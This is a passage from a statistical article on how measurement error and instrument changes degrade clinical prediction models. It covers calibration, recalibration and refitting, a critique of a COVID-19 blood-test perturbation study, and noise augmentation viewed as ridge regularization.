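| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2.92 | 4.25 | 8.25 |

When the error variance doubles to 1, the naive model's mean squared error rises from 1.58 to 2.47. Of this increase, 0.67 is information loss, which no model could avoid, and only 0.22 is mismatch loss. Patients whose predictions are 4 above the average will have outcomes that average only 3 above it.

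The last column shows why correcting the slope for measurement error can make a model more fragile. A model with slope b has a mean squared error of var(ε) + (β − b)²·var(X) + b²·var(U), so the steeper the slope, the more each unit of new measurement error variance raises the mean squared error. With the true slope, a measurement error variance of 1 brings the mean squared error to 4.25, which is the variance of the outcome, so predicting the average for everyone would do as well.

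The same expression shows that in this linear case a more precise blood test always reduces the squared error, though not as far as it could. At an error variance of 0.25, the predictions are too close to the average, with a calibration slope of 1.2.

A change of patients can also alter the calibration slope. Suppose the blood test stays the same but the model moves to a clinic where true levels have a variance of 0.5 instead of 1. Then λ_use is again 0.5 and the calibration slope 0.75. A poor calibration slope alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the analyser or the population has changed. Repeated readings in the new clinic would show which one did.

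### Simulations with logistic models

Most medical models predict whether something will happen, so the outcome is 0 or 1 and the prediction is a probability, p. The usual method, logistic regression, fits a straight line to the log-odds, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Luijken and colleagues simulated 432 combinations of measurement in training and in use for such models. They repeated each simulation 10,000 times, with 2,000 cases for training and 2,000 for testing.

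The simplest models had one input, whose true values had a variance of 1 and whose measurement error had a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 (λ = 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The table gives the results for purely random error, averaged over the three combinations in each row. The c-statistic is the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

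| Error in use compared with training | c-statistic in training | c-statistic in use | Calibration slope | Brier score in training | Brier score in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.38 | 0.204 | 0.257 |
| Equal | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.00 | 0.217 | 0.218 |
| Smaller | 0.655 | 0.745 | 3.11 | 0.230 | 0.220 |

The formula for straight lines is a close approximation for logistic models. It gives average slopes of about 0.4 for the first row and 2.7 for the last.

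With noisier inputs, the model did worse than predicting a 50% risk for everyone, which would have a Brier score of 0.25 because about half of the simulated patients had the outcome. A calibration slope of 0.38 means that only about 70% of patients with a predicted risk of 90% have the outcome. Training on the noisier inputs would have avoided roughly half of the deterioration, since models trained that way had a Brier score of 0.230.

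With more precise inputs, the models ranked patients better, but their predicted probabilities were far too moderate. At a calibration slope of 3.11, a predicted risk of 60% corresponds to a real risk of about 78%. The Brier score improved from 0.230 to 0.220, but a model trained on the precise inputs would have reached 0.204. Someone who checked only the c-statistic would see the better ranking and miss the poor calibration.

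Luijken and colleagues report wider ranges because they also include changes of scale, with θ at 0.5 or 2. For less precise inputs, the c-statistic fell from 0.75 to between 0.59 and 0.73, and the calibration slope to between 0.25 and 0.43. For more precise inputs, the c-statistic rose from 0.66 to between 0.68 and 0.78, with slopes between 2.2 and 3.2. These changes in measurement are large. In the most extreme pairing, the error variance changes by a factor of 16, and few clinics will see a change that large. Performance suffered less in models with two inputs, especially if the second input was still measured the same way.

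By contrast, a constant shift that made all readings in use 0.25 higher than in training hardly changed the ranking of patients or the calibration slope, but it made the predicted risks too high on average. For models trained on the more precise inputs, the excess was 0.22 in log-odds, so a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to a real risk of about 45%. For models trained on the less precise inputs, the excess was only 0.08. Greater measurement error had attenuated their coefficient, so the same shift moved the predictions less.

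Differential error worsens calibration if it is present only in training or only in use. In one scenario, the error variance of the training inputs was 2 for patients with the outcome and 1 for the others, while in use it was 1 for everyone. The c-statistic rose from 0.66 to 0.71, and the calibration slope was 1.86. When the extra error was present only in use, the c-statistic fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and the slope was 0.55.

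Luijken and colleagues conclude that the most precise measurements aren't necessarily the best ones for training a model, although careful researchers habitually seek them. If clinics will enter a single hurried blood pressure reading, the model should be trained on single hurried readings. For the same reason, testing a model on data from a clinical trial, where staff follow strict measurement protocols, can misrepresent how it will perform in ordinary practice.

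### Estimating the damage in advance

Sometimes a hospital knows before it introduces a model that one input will be measured differently. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, propose a way to estimate the effect on the model's performance from existing data. The analyst describes the new measurement as the old one with a shift, a change of scale and a random error, and searches the literature for plausible values of all three. The analyst then alters the input accordingly in the data set on which the model was tested and recalculates its performance.

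Researchers tested a model that predicts the six-year risk of type 2 diabetes on 15,464 people who had attended a medical examination programme. Staff had measured these people's body mass index (BMI), but users of the model might enter a BMI based on self-reported height and weight. The researchers used studies comparing measured and self-reported BMI to choose a range of errors: a shift of between −1 and 0, a scale factor of between 0.9 and 1, and a random error with a standard deviation of up to 1.5. These errors hardly affected how well the model ranked patients by risk, but in the most extreme cases, predicted risks were about 1.5 times too high.

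That direction is puzzling, because under-reported weights should lower the predicted risks. But in either direction, an error of this size would rarely change what a doctor does, because the average risk was around 1%. The researchers thought it was probably not worth collecting new data to refit the model.

The result could be quite different for another model. In the same paper's simulations of survival models, each with a million cases, random error, shifts and changes of scale reduced an index of accuracy from 0.17 to as low as −0.17. A negative value means the predictions are less accurate than assigning every patient the average risk.

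### What happened when instruments changed

Patients measured both ways provide the cleanest evidence, because nothing else differs. Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020), in *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*, examined nine changes in measurement in models for ovarian cancer, hereditary bowel cancer and early pregnancy. Calibration slopes ranged from 0.50 to 1.67, but most of the changes did little. Using a tumour's mean diameter instead of its largest diameter left the slope at 1.00. Switching between two laboratory kits for the pregnancy hormone hCG gave a slope of 1.01 in one direction and 0.86 in the other, with wide margins of error. In both cases the two measurements were almost perfectly correlated. Omitting the original model's 50-millimetre cap on one tumour measurement lowered the slope to 0.71.

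Measuring hCG in urine instead of blood serum did the most harm. The table uses a rescaled Brier score that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that predicts the average risk for everyone.

| Model trained on | Used on | c-statistic | Rescaled Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serum | Serum | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Serum | Urine | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Urine | Urine | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Urine | Serum | 0.89 | 0.15 |

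Training on urine samples nearly doubles the score for urine, from 0.14 to 0.27, but half of the original 0.54 cannot be recovered. In the last row, the real-data counterpart of the simulations with more precise inputs, switching from urine to serum improved the ranking but made the probabilities worse, partly because urine readings were much higher on average. The data came from only 75 patients, so the exact figures are very uncertain.

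A single error variance can't describe the measurement error in images, but changing the machine can still shift an image model's scores. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI system on 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine in a Swiss screening programme. The system scored each image from 0 to 100 for suspicion of cancer. After adjustment for age, breast density and other differences between the women, images from the Philips machine scored about 10 points lower than those from the Siemens and GE machines. With the same threshold for all three, the system flagged 23.5% of the Siemens images but only 5.0% of the Philips images, and it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips images.

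Setting a separate threshold for each machine reduced the share of flagged images from 18.6% to 12.7% overall and the number of missed cancers on the Philips machine from 12 to 8, which was still one in four. A separate threshold can correct for scores that are uniformly too low, but not for a reduced ability to distinguish cancers from healthy tissue. According to the manufacturer, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

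A similar problem appeared in Britain, even between two machines from the same manufacturer. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found that Google's mammography system would have recalled 10.9% of women screened on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those screened on an older one. When the researchers ran the system live at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women at the two screening services, well above the target. It ranked cases as well as before, so the problem was the threshold. The machines can't be the whole explanation, because the original threshold came from 2016 data and human readers' results had also changed by the time of the live test in 2023.

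Recalibrating a model for a new instrument can greatly reduce its error if its predictions still rank patients well. In *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models and Conventional Formulas*, Orhan, Deniz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate LDL cholesterol from three other blood fats, using 11,681 patients tested on a Roche analyser. The average error was 17.8 mg/dL for other patients tested on a Roche analyser, 16.9 on a Siemens analyser and 30.8 on a Beckman analyser. Recalibration for the Beckman analyser reduced the model's error there to 8.7. This is lower than the error on the Roche analyser, so the recalibration must have corrected more than a change in the inputs. The Beckman patients were a different group with higher cholesterol, and the Beckman analyser had measured their LDL cholesterol as well as the inputs.

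In the worst case, a model loses all ability to discriminate when its inputs are measured differently, and recalibration can't restore it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability*, trained a model to recognise antibiotic-resistant bacteria from their mass spectra, which record the masses of the molecules in a sample. On later samples from the same instrument, the c-statistic was 0.83. On data from three other instruments, it was between 0.45 and 0.54, no better than chance, and the calibration slopes were close to 0. Li and colleagues don't attribute the whole failure to the instruments, because the bacteria also came from other populations and some data sets defined resistance differently.

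### Recalibration and refitting

The simplest repair is to adjust only the model's output. If the predictions are too high or too low on average, changing the intercept is enough. If they are also too extreme or too close to the average, the analyst regresses the outcomes on the predictions and multiplies the predictions by the resulting slope. In the running example with an error variance of 1, that slope is 0.75, which changes the naive slope of 1.33 to 1.33 × 0.75 = 1.00. The prediction error falls from 2.47 to 2.25, the minimum for these inputs.

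With several inputs, recalibration usually can't remove the whole mismatch loss, because it multiplies all coefficients by the same factor. If the model also uses the second, exactly measured marker from the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two markers, it learns coefficients of 1.20 and 0.40. When the first marker's error variance rises to 1, the best coefficients become 0.86 and 0.57, so one should fall and the other rise. The unchanged model then has a mean squared error of 2.17. Recalibration lowers this to 2.02 and refitting lowers it to 1.96, so recalibration achieves about 70% of the reduction that refitting would.

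Both repairs need outcomes from the new setting, which can take a long time to collect. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that testing a model in a new place requires at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. In the British live test, 9,266 screenings produced 73 cancers, so even the lower figure would have required more than 12,000 screenings. Kelly and colleagues therefore adjusted the threshold after about two weeks using recall rates, which are known at once. This brought the AI's recall rates down to 6.7% and 10%. Adjusting the threshold this way works only if the share of women who ought to be recalled has stayed roughly the same.

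Testing a new threshold on the same data used to choose it can also overstate how well it works. Blum and colleagues chose and tested their thresholds on the same women. In Li and colleagues' study, a threshold chosen on the test samples detected 69% of resistant bacteria, while one fixed beforehand detected 49%.

The ratio λ_use/λ_train can be used to recalibrate a model without outcome data. Repeated readings on each instrument give the two error variances, and the ordinary readings give the total variances. In the running example, the reliability ratios are 0.67 before the change and 0.5 after it, so the correction factor is 0.75. The correction requires classical error, a linear model with one input, and an unchanged relationship between the true input and the outcome.

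A more obvious method does not reduce the error. An analyst could measure some patients on both instruments, use the new readings to predict the old ones, and enter these predictions into the old model. Predicting one noisy reading from the other has a slope of only 0.5, which is then multiplied by the old model's flattened slope of 1.33. The combined slope is 0.67, and the mean squared error is 2.47, the same as with no repair. Paired readings are still useful for finding a constant shift, which is the average difference between the instruments.

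Stored control samples serve the same purpose. *A multivariate cell-based liquid biopsy for lung nodule risk stratification*, a study of a blood test, ran 31 controls with both the old and the new batch of reagents and found discrepancies in 50 of the 85 genes measured. Two models that left out those genes still distinguished patients better than chance.

Refitting the model on inputs from the new instrument is the most thorough repair, but it also needs the most new cases, because every coefficient has to be estimated again. If the new instrument is less precise and the old training data still exist, adding random noise to the old inputs can substitute for collecting new ones. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to avoid repairs by combining models from several health databases. The combined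 model ranked patients better in a database that had not been used to build it, but its calibration there was still poor.

Clinics can make any of these repairs only if someone notices that one is needed. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends checking calibration regularly, then making simple updates to the intercept and slope, and retraining if these fail. For their own instrument, Li and colleagues plan to retrain every six months and whenever performance drops below a preset level. A new version replaces the old one only if it does at least as well on recent samples that it was not trained on.

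## A blood-test experiment in which accuracy collapsed and recovered

A patient's blood values vary slightly from day to day, even on the same instrument, and a model's predictions vary with them. Campagner and colleagues, whose simulated white-cell counts appeared earlier, tested how much this ordinary variation harms models that detect COVID-19 from routine blood tests. When they perturbed the test values, the accuracy of seven standard models fell to no better than guessing. Models trained with the variation lost almost no accuracy. The experiment shows a large mismatch loss, but its design doesn't support the conclusion that repeating a blood test makes a model less accurate.

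### Seven models and a simulated second blood test

The data came from 1,422 patients who arrived at the emergency departments of two Milan hospitals between February and May 2020. The inputs were 18 blood values, age and sex. The outcome was infection, which 53% of the patients had. Swab tests determined who was infected, supplemented by chest imaging in 165 uncertain cases.

The seven models were logistic regression, a support vector machine, nearest neighbours, naive Bayes and three kinds of decision-tree ensemble (random forest, extra trees and gradient boosting). The researchers used the software's defaults for nearly all settings. They split the patients into three parts and tested each model on each part after training it on the other two. They repeated this threefold cross-validation 100 times with new splits.

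Each model faced every test patient twice, once with the recorded values and once with perturbed ones. To perturb a value, the researchers drew a new one from a normal distribution centred on the recorded value. Its spread was

recorded value × √(CVA² + CVI²),

where CVA is the coefficient of variation for analytical variation and CVI the one for biological variation. For uninfected patients, both came from published studies of healthy people. For infected patients, the researchers estimated the biological part from repeated tests during hospital stays. An uninfected patient's white-cell count, for example, has an analytical variation of 1.9% and a biological variation of 11.1%, which combine to 11.3%. A count of 8.65 therefore received a random error with a standard deviation of 0.97.

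The table gives the best result in each column, so the figures in the first and last rows don't always come from the same model. The c-statistic is the same measure as the AUC in the paper.

| Model | c-statistic, recorded values | c-statistic, perturbed values | Accuracy, recorded values | Accuracy, perturbed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard model | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Support vector machine alone | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
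| Best model trained with the variation | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Random forest and extra trees were the best standard models on the recorded values, but they lost more accuracy than the support vector machine did. An accuracy of 0.50 is worse than the 0.53 that would come from declaring every patient infected.

The accuracy is also lower than a c-statistic of 0.69 would suggest. If the scores of infected and uninfected patients are normally distributed with equal spread, a model with that c-statistic can classify about 64% of patients correctly at the best threshold. The perturbation must therefore have done more than worsen the ranking of patients. It apparently pushed many scores to the wrong side of the threshold, and a new threshold might have recovered part of the lost accuracy.

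### How much of the loss was mismatch

The models in the last row of the table used the same patients and the same kind of perturbed test values. Some were trained on 100 perturbed copies of each training patient, and others on records that represented each patient as a cloud of possible values. Gradient boosting trained on perturbed copies reached a c-statistic of 0.86 and an accuracy of 0.79 on the perturbed test values.

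If a c-statistic of 0.86 was possible with the perturbed values, information lost to the perturbation can account for only about 0.01 of the fall from 0.87 to 0.69. The other 0.17 was mismatch loss. By the same reasoning, mismatch accounts for 0.29 of the 0.30 lost in accuracy.

The perturbations are small enough to make this plausible. The next table shows their size for a patient with average values, alongside the spread between patients.

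| Blood value | Mean | Standard deviation between patients | Perturbation, uninfected | Perturbation, infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White cells (billion per litre) | 8.65 | 4.77 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Lymphocytes (% of white cells) | 18.6 | 11.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Neutrophils (% of white cells) | 72.5 | 13.4 | 10.8 | 2.4 |
| Lactate dehydrogenase (U/L) | 333 | 218 | 20 | 13 |
| Calcium (mmol/L) | 2.20 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

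Except for calcium and for neutrophils in uninfected patients, the perturbations are at most about a fifth of the spread between patients. Adding them to the white-cell counts raises the variance by at most 4%.

But errors this small make the collapse hard to explain. For the support vector machine's c-statistic to fall from 0.81 to 0.69, the variance of its scores among patients with the same diagnosis would have to roughly triple (again assuming normal distributions). Such small errors shouldn't have that large an effect on a model whose predictions change smoothly with its inputs, such as logistic regression, one of the seven.

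### The recorded values already contain the error

The objections that follow rest on the method as Campagner and colleagues printed it, not on a rerun of their experiment.

A recorded blood value, W = X + U, already contains one error, U. The perturbation adds a second error, U′, of about the same size, so the test value becomes X + U + U′, with an error variance of about 2·var(U). The standard models were therefore trained on values with one error and tested on values with two.

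A real second blood test has only one error. If the errors in a new patient's two readings, W₁ and W₂, come from the same distribution, the pair (W₁, Y) has the same distribution as the pair (W₂, Y). For any model h that is already fixed, and any measure of loss,

E[loss(h(W₁), Y)] = E[loss(h(W₂), Y)].

The equation holds even if the model is crude, jagged or badly calibrated. The model's average accuracy on the second blood test will be the same as on the first, apart from chance. The equation fails if the patient's condition has changed between the tests. It also fails if the first reading was in the training data, because the model may have overfitted to that reading.

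In the running example, the naive model's mean squared error is 1.58 on either blood test. It rises to 2.47 if an analyst adds simulated error with a variance of 0.5 to the first reading, as it did when the blood test became twice as noisy.

A realistic simulation of a second reading has to allow for the luck in the first. When everything is normally distributed and values are counted from their average, the second reading of a patient whose first reading was W₁ has

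mean λW₁ and variance (1 + λ)·var(U).

In the running example, patients with a first reading of 3 have second readings that average 2, with a variance of 0.83. The paper's method would centre the second readings on 3 and give them a variance of 0.5. Across all patients, correctly simulated second readings have the original variance of 1.5, whereas the paper's method inflates it to 2.

Campagner and colleagues support their experiment with a theoretical argument. Learning theory usually divides a model's expected error into three parts: the error of the best possible rule, the extra error from considering only one family of models, and the extra error from picking an imperfect member of that family. They add a fourth part for variation within a patient, and they interpret the experiment as evidence that this part can be large. The 2023 version defines it as the expected difference between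 the model's losses on two draws from the same patient's distribution. For a fixed model, the expected loss is the same on both draws, so the fourth part is zero.

The 2022 preprint by Campagner and colleagues defines the term slightly differently, taking the second draw from the whole population of possible records. The average over patients is the same, so the term is again zero. It can be positive only if one of the draws was used to train the model, and then it measures ordinary overfitting, which cross-validation already detects. Variation within patients does increase error, but through the information loss, which is part of the error of the best possible rule.

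Counting the error twice explains why performance fell instead of staying level, but not how far it fell. For a linear model based on the white-cell count of uninfected patients, doubling the error would lower the calibration slope from 1 to about 0.96, which is too small a change to notice.

### Noise that depends on the diagnosis

The size of each perturbation depends on whether the patient has COVID-19, so the error is differential. For neutrophils, the biological variation is 14.6% in uninfected patients and 1.4% in infected ones. It is hard to believe, as these figures imply, that the neutrophil share is ten times as steady in acutely ill patients, some of whom stayed in hospital for a month, as in healthy volunteers. The two figures come from different studies, and part of the difference may reflect how each study estimated the variation.

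The dependence can also reveal the diagnosis. Neutrophils, lymphocytes, monocytes, eosinophils and basophils are the five main types of white cell, and their shares add up to 100%. The researchers perturbed each share independently, so the perturbed shares no longer add up to 100%. With the printed coefficients, their total has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points for an average uninfected patient and 2.7 for an average infected one. Someone who knew nothing about COVID-19 could obtain a c-statistic of about 0.85 by ranking perturbed patients by how far their total is from 100%.

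A model trained on perturbed copies could learn this trick, and its recovery would then not show that the medical information had survived. The models apparently didn't learn much of it, because gradient boosting scored about the same on perturbed values as on recorded ones, where every total is 100. A model that combined the trick with the medical information should have done clearly better on the perturbed values. The conclusion about mismatch therefore probably holds, though it is less certain than the neat figures make it look.

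The broken totals may also have contributed to the collapse. In the training data, the five shares always added up to 100%, so the standard models had no examples of patients like a perturbed one whose shares add up to 120%. Campagner and colleagues checked that the perturbed data looked realistic, but they compared the distributions of four blood values one at a time, which can't detect a broken relationship between values. They acknowledge that their model of the variation ignores dependencies between blood values, and they call for more general models.

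The methods that represent a patient as a cloud of values have a more direct problem. The printed procedure for evaluating them (Algorithm 3) builds each test patient's cloud with the coefficients for that patient's true diagnosis, so the width of the cloud reveals the diagnosis. For white cells, the width is 11.3% of the value if the patient is uninfected and 3.8% if infected. A clinic could not build such a cloud, because it would not yet know the diagnosis.

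The models' accuracy was at most 0.80, whereas fully exploiting the width would have made them almost perfect. They may have made little use of it, or the program may not have followed the printed procedure. In a worked example with three new patients, the paper applies one coefficient to everyone, as a clinic would have to. The gradient boosting result is the better evidence because that model was trained on perturbed copies, which are ordinary numbers instead of clouds.

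### A standard deviation in the place of a variance

The paper multiplies the coefficient of variation by the recorded value to get the spread of the perturbation, and calls the result an entry in a covariance matrix. That product is a standard deviation, but the diagonal of a covariance matrix contains variances. The difference could be a slip in the notation or an error in the program. Some functions for drawing normally distributed values expect a standard deviation and others a covariance matrix, so a programmer who follows the printed formula could easily supply the wrong one.

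Calcium, for example, has a combined coefficient of variation of 3.5% and a mean of 2.20, so its perturbation should have a standard deviation of 0.077. If the program treated 0.077 as a variance, the standard deviation would be its square root, 0.28. Calcium varies between patients by only 0.17, so the perturbed values would be mostly noise. The error for basophils in uninfected patients would also rise, from 0.04 to 0.21, compared with a spread of 0.27 between patients.

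For values with a spread above 1, the same slip makes the perturbation too small. The error in lactate dehydrogenase would shrink from 20 to 4.5. The slip could have made a model that relied heavily on calcium collapse, but it wouldn't obviously ruin all seven models.

Another suspicious number in the paper is the biological variation of the liver enzyme AST in infected patients. It is printed as 0.52, or 52%, while the other blood values in these patients have variations between 1% and 10%. It may be a misprint for 0.052, but the program seems to have used the larger figure. When the researchers compared the distributions before and after the perturbation, the p-value was 1 for lymphocytes, white cells and neutrophils but 0.104 for AST. An error of 52% in half of the patients would shift the distribution about that much, while an error of 5% would barely change it.

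Reading the code would settle most of these questions, but both openly available versions of the paper print the placeholder "anonymizedurl" where its address should be, and no public repository is easy to find. The final version in the journal *Applied Soft Computing* may give the real address. Without the code, readers can't tell whether the perturbations had the intended size, whether the clouds for test patients depended on the diagnosis, or whether the program prepared recorded and perturbed values in the same way before passing them to the models. The printed text is unreliable on such details. For example, it gives a maximum depth of 0 for the trees in one model, which would allow no splits.

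The method as printed does show that the perturbed test values contain more error than the training values. The experiment therefore measures what happens when inputs become noisier between training and use, not when a clinic repeats the same blood test.

### What a second measurement does change

A model can be equally accurate on Monday's and Tuesday's blood tests and still give many patients a different answer. If its yes-or-no diagnoses are right for 80% of patients on each day, they can change for as many as 40% of patients between the two days, because the mistakes may fall on different people.

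For a linear model with slope b, the predictions from two readings of the same patient differ by

P₁ − P₂ = b(U₁ − U₂),

which has a standard deviation of b·√(2·var(U)). In the running example, this is 1.33 for the naive model. With the true slope of 2 it would be 2, so correcting the slope for attenuation also makes each patient's prediction less stable.

Suppose a doctor treats every patient whose prediction is above average. If the values are normally distributed, a second reading would change the decision for a fraction arccos(λ)/π of patients. This is 27% for the λ of 2/3 in the running example, and still 14% for a λ of 0.9. Nearly all of these patients have true levels close to the threshold, where the decision was uncertain anyway.

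Doctors have worried about such reversals for decades. In *Computer treason*, Spodick and Bishop (1997) compared computer readings of 92 unselected pairs of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The recordings in each pair were made one minute apart, and the computer's interpretations differed grossly in 36 pairs (39%).

The hearts had probably changed much less. In *Clinical added value of triplicate electrocardiograms*, three clinicians reviewed 505 sets of three recordings, each set taken within ten minutes, and noted changes within only four sets (0.8%), all rhythm disturbances. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the triplicates came from a large research facility whose volunteers may have been healthier than the patients in the 1997 pairs. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that small differences between recordings led the program to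 different diagnoses.

Misplaced electrodes are a less likely cause. *Effect of electrode positioning on ECG interpretation by computer* simulated shifted electrodes on 746 people and found important changes in the computer's classification in at most 6% of cases. The result may depend on the program, and the 1997 figure describes software that is almost thirty years old. But the problem persists. McLaren (2022), a collection of cases for emergency doctors, describes an 80-year-old who had two recordings 30 seconds apart after a fall. The computer measured the corrected QT interval, which reflects how long the heart's main chambers take to recover after each beat, as 616 milliseconds in one recording and 493 in the other. Only the first value called for immediate treatment.

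The output of a model with several inputs can also be far more stable than any of those inputs. In *Robustness of steroidomics-based machine learning for diagnosis of primary aldosteronism*, Eisenhofer, Peitzsch and colleagues (2025) studied a support vector machine that combines the levels of seven steroids into a score for the probability of primary aldosteronism. In this condition, the adrenal glands produce too much of the hormone aldosterone, which raises blood pressure. The researchers took blood from 77 patients on three different days and calculated how much each quantity varied within a patient.

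| Quantity | Coefficient of variation within a patient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability score | 7% | 5–9% |
| 18-hydroxycortisol | 25% | 21–28% |
| 18-oxocortisol | 36% | 29–43% |
| Aldosterone | 38% | 32–42% |
| Ratio of aldosterone to renin | 46% | 38–55% |

Instrument error also affected the score less than it affected the seven steroids. In repeated measurements of pooled control plasma, the score varied by 2.5% and the steroids by 12% on average. When two laboratories analysed the same 47 specimens, their scores agreed closely.

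Part of this stability is probably real, because errors in seven steroids partly cancel when a model combines them, but part comes from the scale. A probability can't exceed 1, so a score near the top has little room to rise, whereas a hormone level can double. A 7% fall in a score of 0.95, to 0.88, looks minor, but it cuts the odds of disease from 19 to 1 to less than 8 to 1. The coefficient of variation also depends on the average score, so the same absolute change produces a larger coefficient in a patient with a low score. For a doctor, the more useful figure would be the share of patients whose score crosses the treatment threshold between visits.

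A model that gives every patient the same probability is perfectly stable, with a coefficient of variation of zero, but it is useless. The best prediction from W changes when W changes, so a model that didn't use new readings would lose accuracy.

Predictions can also change without any new measurement. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, point out that retraining the same model on the same data can give a patient a materially different risk estimate, because training starts from random values and proceeds partly at random. According to *Empirical Evidence of the Hidden Costs of Overparameterization*, summaries such as accuracy and the c-statistic hide how much individual predictions vary between training runs. To isolate the effect of measurement, an analyst has to apply a single trained model, kept fixed,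 to two real samples from each patient.

Campagner and colleagues had data for at least half of such a test. The companion study that supplied their estimates for infected patients made repeated observations of 1,104 people with COVID-19 for up to 31 days in hospital. Applying the trained models to samples from consecutive days would have shown how often a patient's diagnosis changed, although some changes would have reflected the course of the disease. Few research groups collect the data that tests of this kind need. *Show and tell* (Marconi and Cabitza, 2025) found that even the more familiar check, on patients from another setting, appeared in fewer than 4% of the studies published in leading medical informatics journals over 13 years.

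## Training on deliberately perturbed copies of the data

When a new instrument is less precise than the old one, an analyst can prepare a model for it by adding random noise to the old training inputs and retraining the model. This method, called noise augmentation, works with almost any kind of model. It requires an estimate of the extra error but no outcome data from the new setting. Gradient boosting trained this way lost almost no accuracy in the blood-test experiment.

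The procedure is short:

1. For each training record (W, Y), draw r random errors V from the distribution of the extra error expected in use.
2. Make r copies of the record, (W + V, Y), each with a different error and all with the original outcome.
3. Train the model on the copies as if they were ordinary records.

The copies keep the original outcome because using a less precise analyser doesn't change the patient's illness. A neural network goes through its training data many times, in passes called epochs, so programmers usually draw a new error for each record in every epoch instead of storing copies.

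### Noise as a penalty on large coefficients

Take one record and a linear model with a single coefficient b. If V has mean zero and variance s, the squared error averaged over all possible values of V is

E[(Y − b(W + V))²] = (Y − bW)² + s·b².

The cross term vanishes because V has mean zero. If there are several inputs, each with independent noise, the last term becomes s·(b₁² + b₂² + …). Ridge regression, a standard method for keeping coefficients small, adds this same term to the mean squared error. Training on a very large number of noisy copies therefore gives the same linear model as ridge regression with a penalty of s.

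In the running example, the resulting slope is

b = cov(W, Y) / (var(W) + s) = 2 / (1.5 + s).

The attenuation formula applies here too, with the added noise counted as further measurement error. The analyst flattens the slope on purpose, because the best slope for noisier inputs is flatter.

Analysts usually choose a ridge penalty by trying several values on held-out records. But they can't use records from the old instrument to find the penalty the new one requires, so they have to estimate s from repeated readings or published error variances.

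### How much noise to add

Suppose the error variance of the blood test is 0.5 in training and 1 in use. The table shows the effect of adding different amounts of noise to the training inputs.

| Noise variance added | Learned slope | Mean squared error at an error variance of 1 | Mean squared error if the error variance stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 2.47 | 1.58 |
| 0.25 | 1.14 | 2.29 | 1.64 |
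| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.33 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 2.62 | 2.45 |

Adding noise with a variance of 0.5 gives the best possible slope. Adding 1.0 overshoots, because the training inputs already contain an error variance of 0.5 and the total becomes 1.5. That is still better than adding nothing, but adding 2 is worse. The last column shows how much augmentation worsens the predictions if the clinic keeps its old blood test after all.

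The full 1.0 would be right if the training inputs were exact. For exact inputs with a variance of 1, *Student-Teacher Learning from Clean Inputs to Noisy Inputs* (2021) derives that the best linear model has the true coefficients divided by 1 plus the noise variance. In the running example, the coefficient is 2/(1 + 1) = 1.

The argument for matching also applies to nonlinear models. If the old error plus the added noise has the same distribution as the new error, the pairs (W + V, Y) have the same joint distribution as those from the new instrument. A naive model trained on them therefore estimates E[Y|W] for the new instrument. This requires that the patient population be otherwise the same, and that neither the added noise nor the new instrument's extra error depend on the outcome.

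With several inputs, each needs its own amount of noise. In the earlier example with a second, exactly measured marker, the unchanged model had a mean squared error of 2.17 after the blood test became noisier. Adding noise with a variance of 0.5 to the first marker alone gives coefficients of 0.86 and 0.57 and an error of 1.96. Refitting on new data would give the same result but require new outcomes. Ordinary ridge regression with a penalty of 0.5 on both coefficients gives 0.91 and 0.36 and an error of 2.00, because it penalizes the exact marker as if it had become noisier too.

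Augmentation can't remove the mismatch loss when the inputs are more precise in use than in training. At an error variance of 0.25, the best slope is 1.60, and any added noise moves the model further away from it. The formula would need s = −0.25, but no random noise has a negative variance. A ridge penalty, however, can be negative, and Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, show that a negative penalty can be optimal when the data in use differ from the training data. (Simulation–extrapolation, a correction method, adds noise for the opposite purpose: to work out what the model would have learned with less of it.)

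### The penalty in a neural network

Noise acts as a penalty in neural networks too, as earlier work had already shown when Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, reduced that penalty to a simpler form. Let f(W) be the network's prediction. For small noise, a Taylor expansion, which approximates f near W by its first and second derivatives, gives

E[(f(W + V) − Y)²] ≈ (f(W) − Y)² + s·‖∇f(W)‖² + s·(f(W) − Y)·∇²f(W).

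Here ‖∇f‖² is the sum of the squared slopes of f in all input directions, and ∇²f is the sum of its second derivatives. Bishop shows that the last term can be dropped because, at the minimum, f(W) is close to the average outcome at each W, so the differences f(W) − Y nearly cancel. The remaining term penalizes steep predictions. In a linear model the slopes are the coefficients and the second derivatives are zero, so this term becomes the ridge penalty and the formula is exact.

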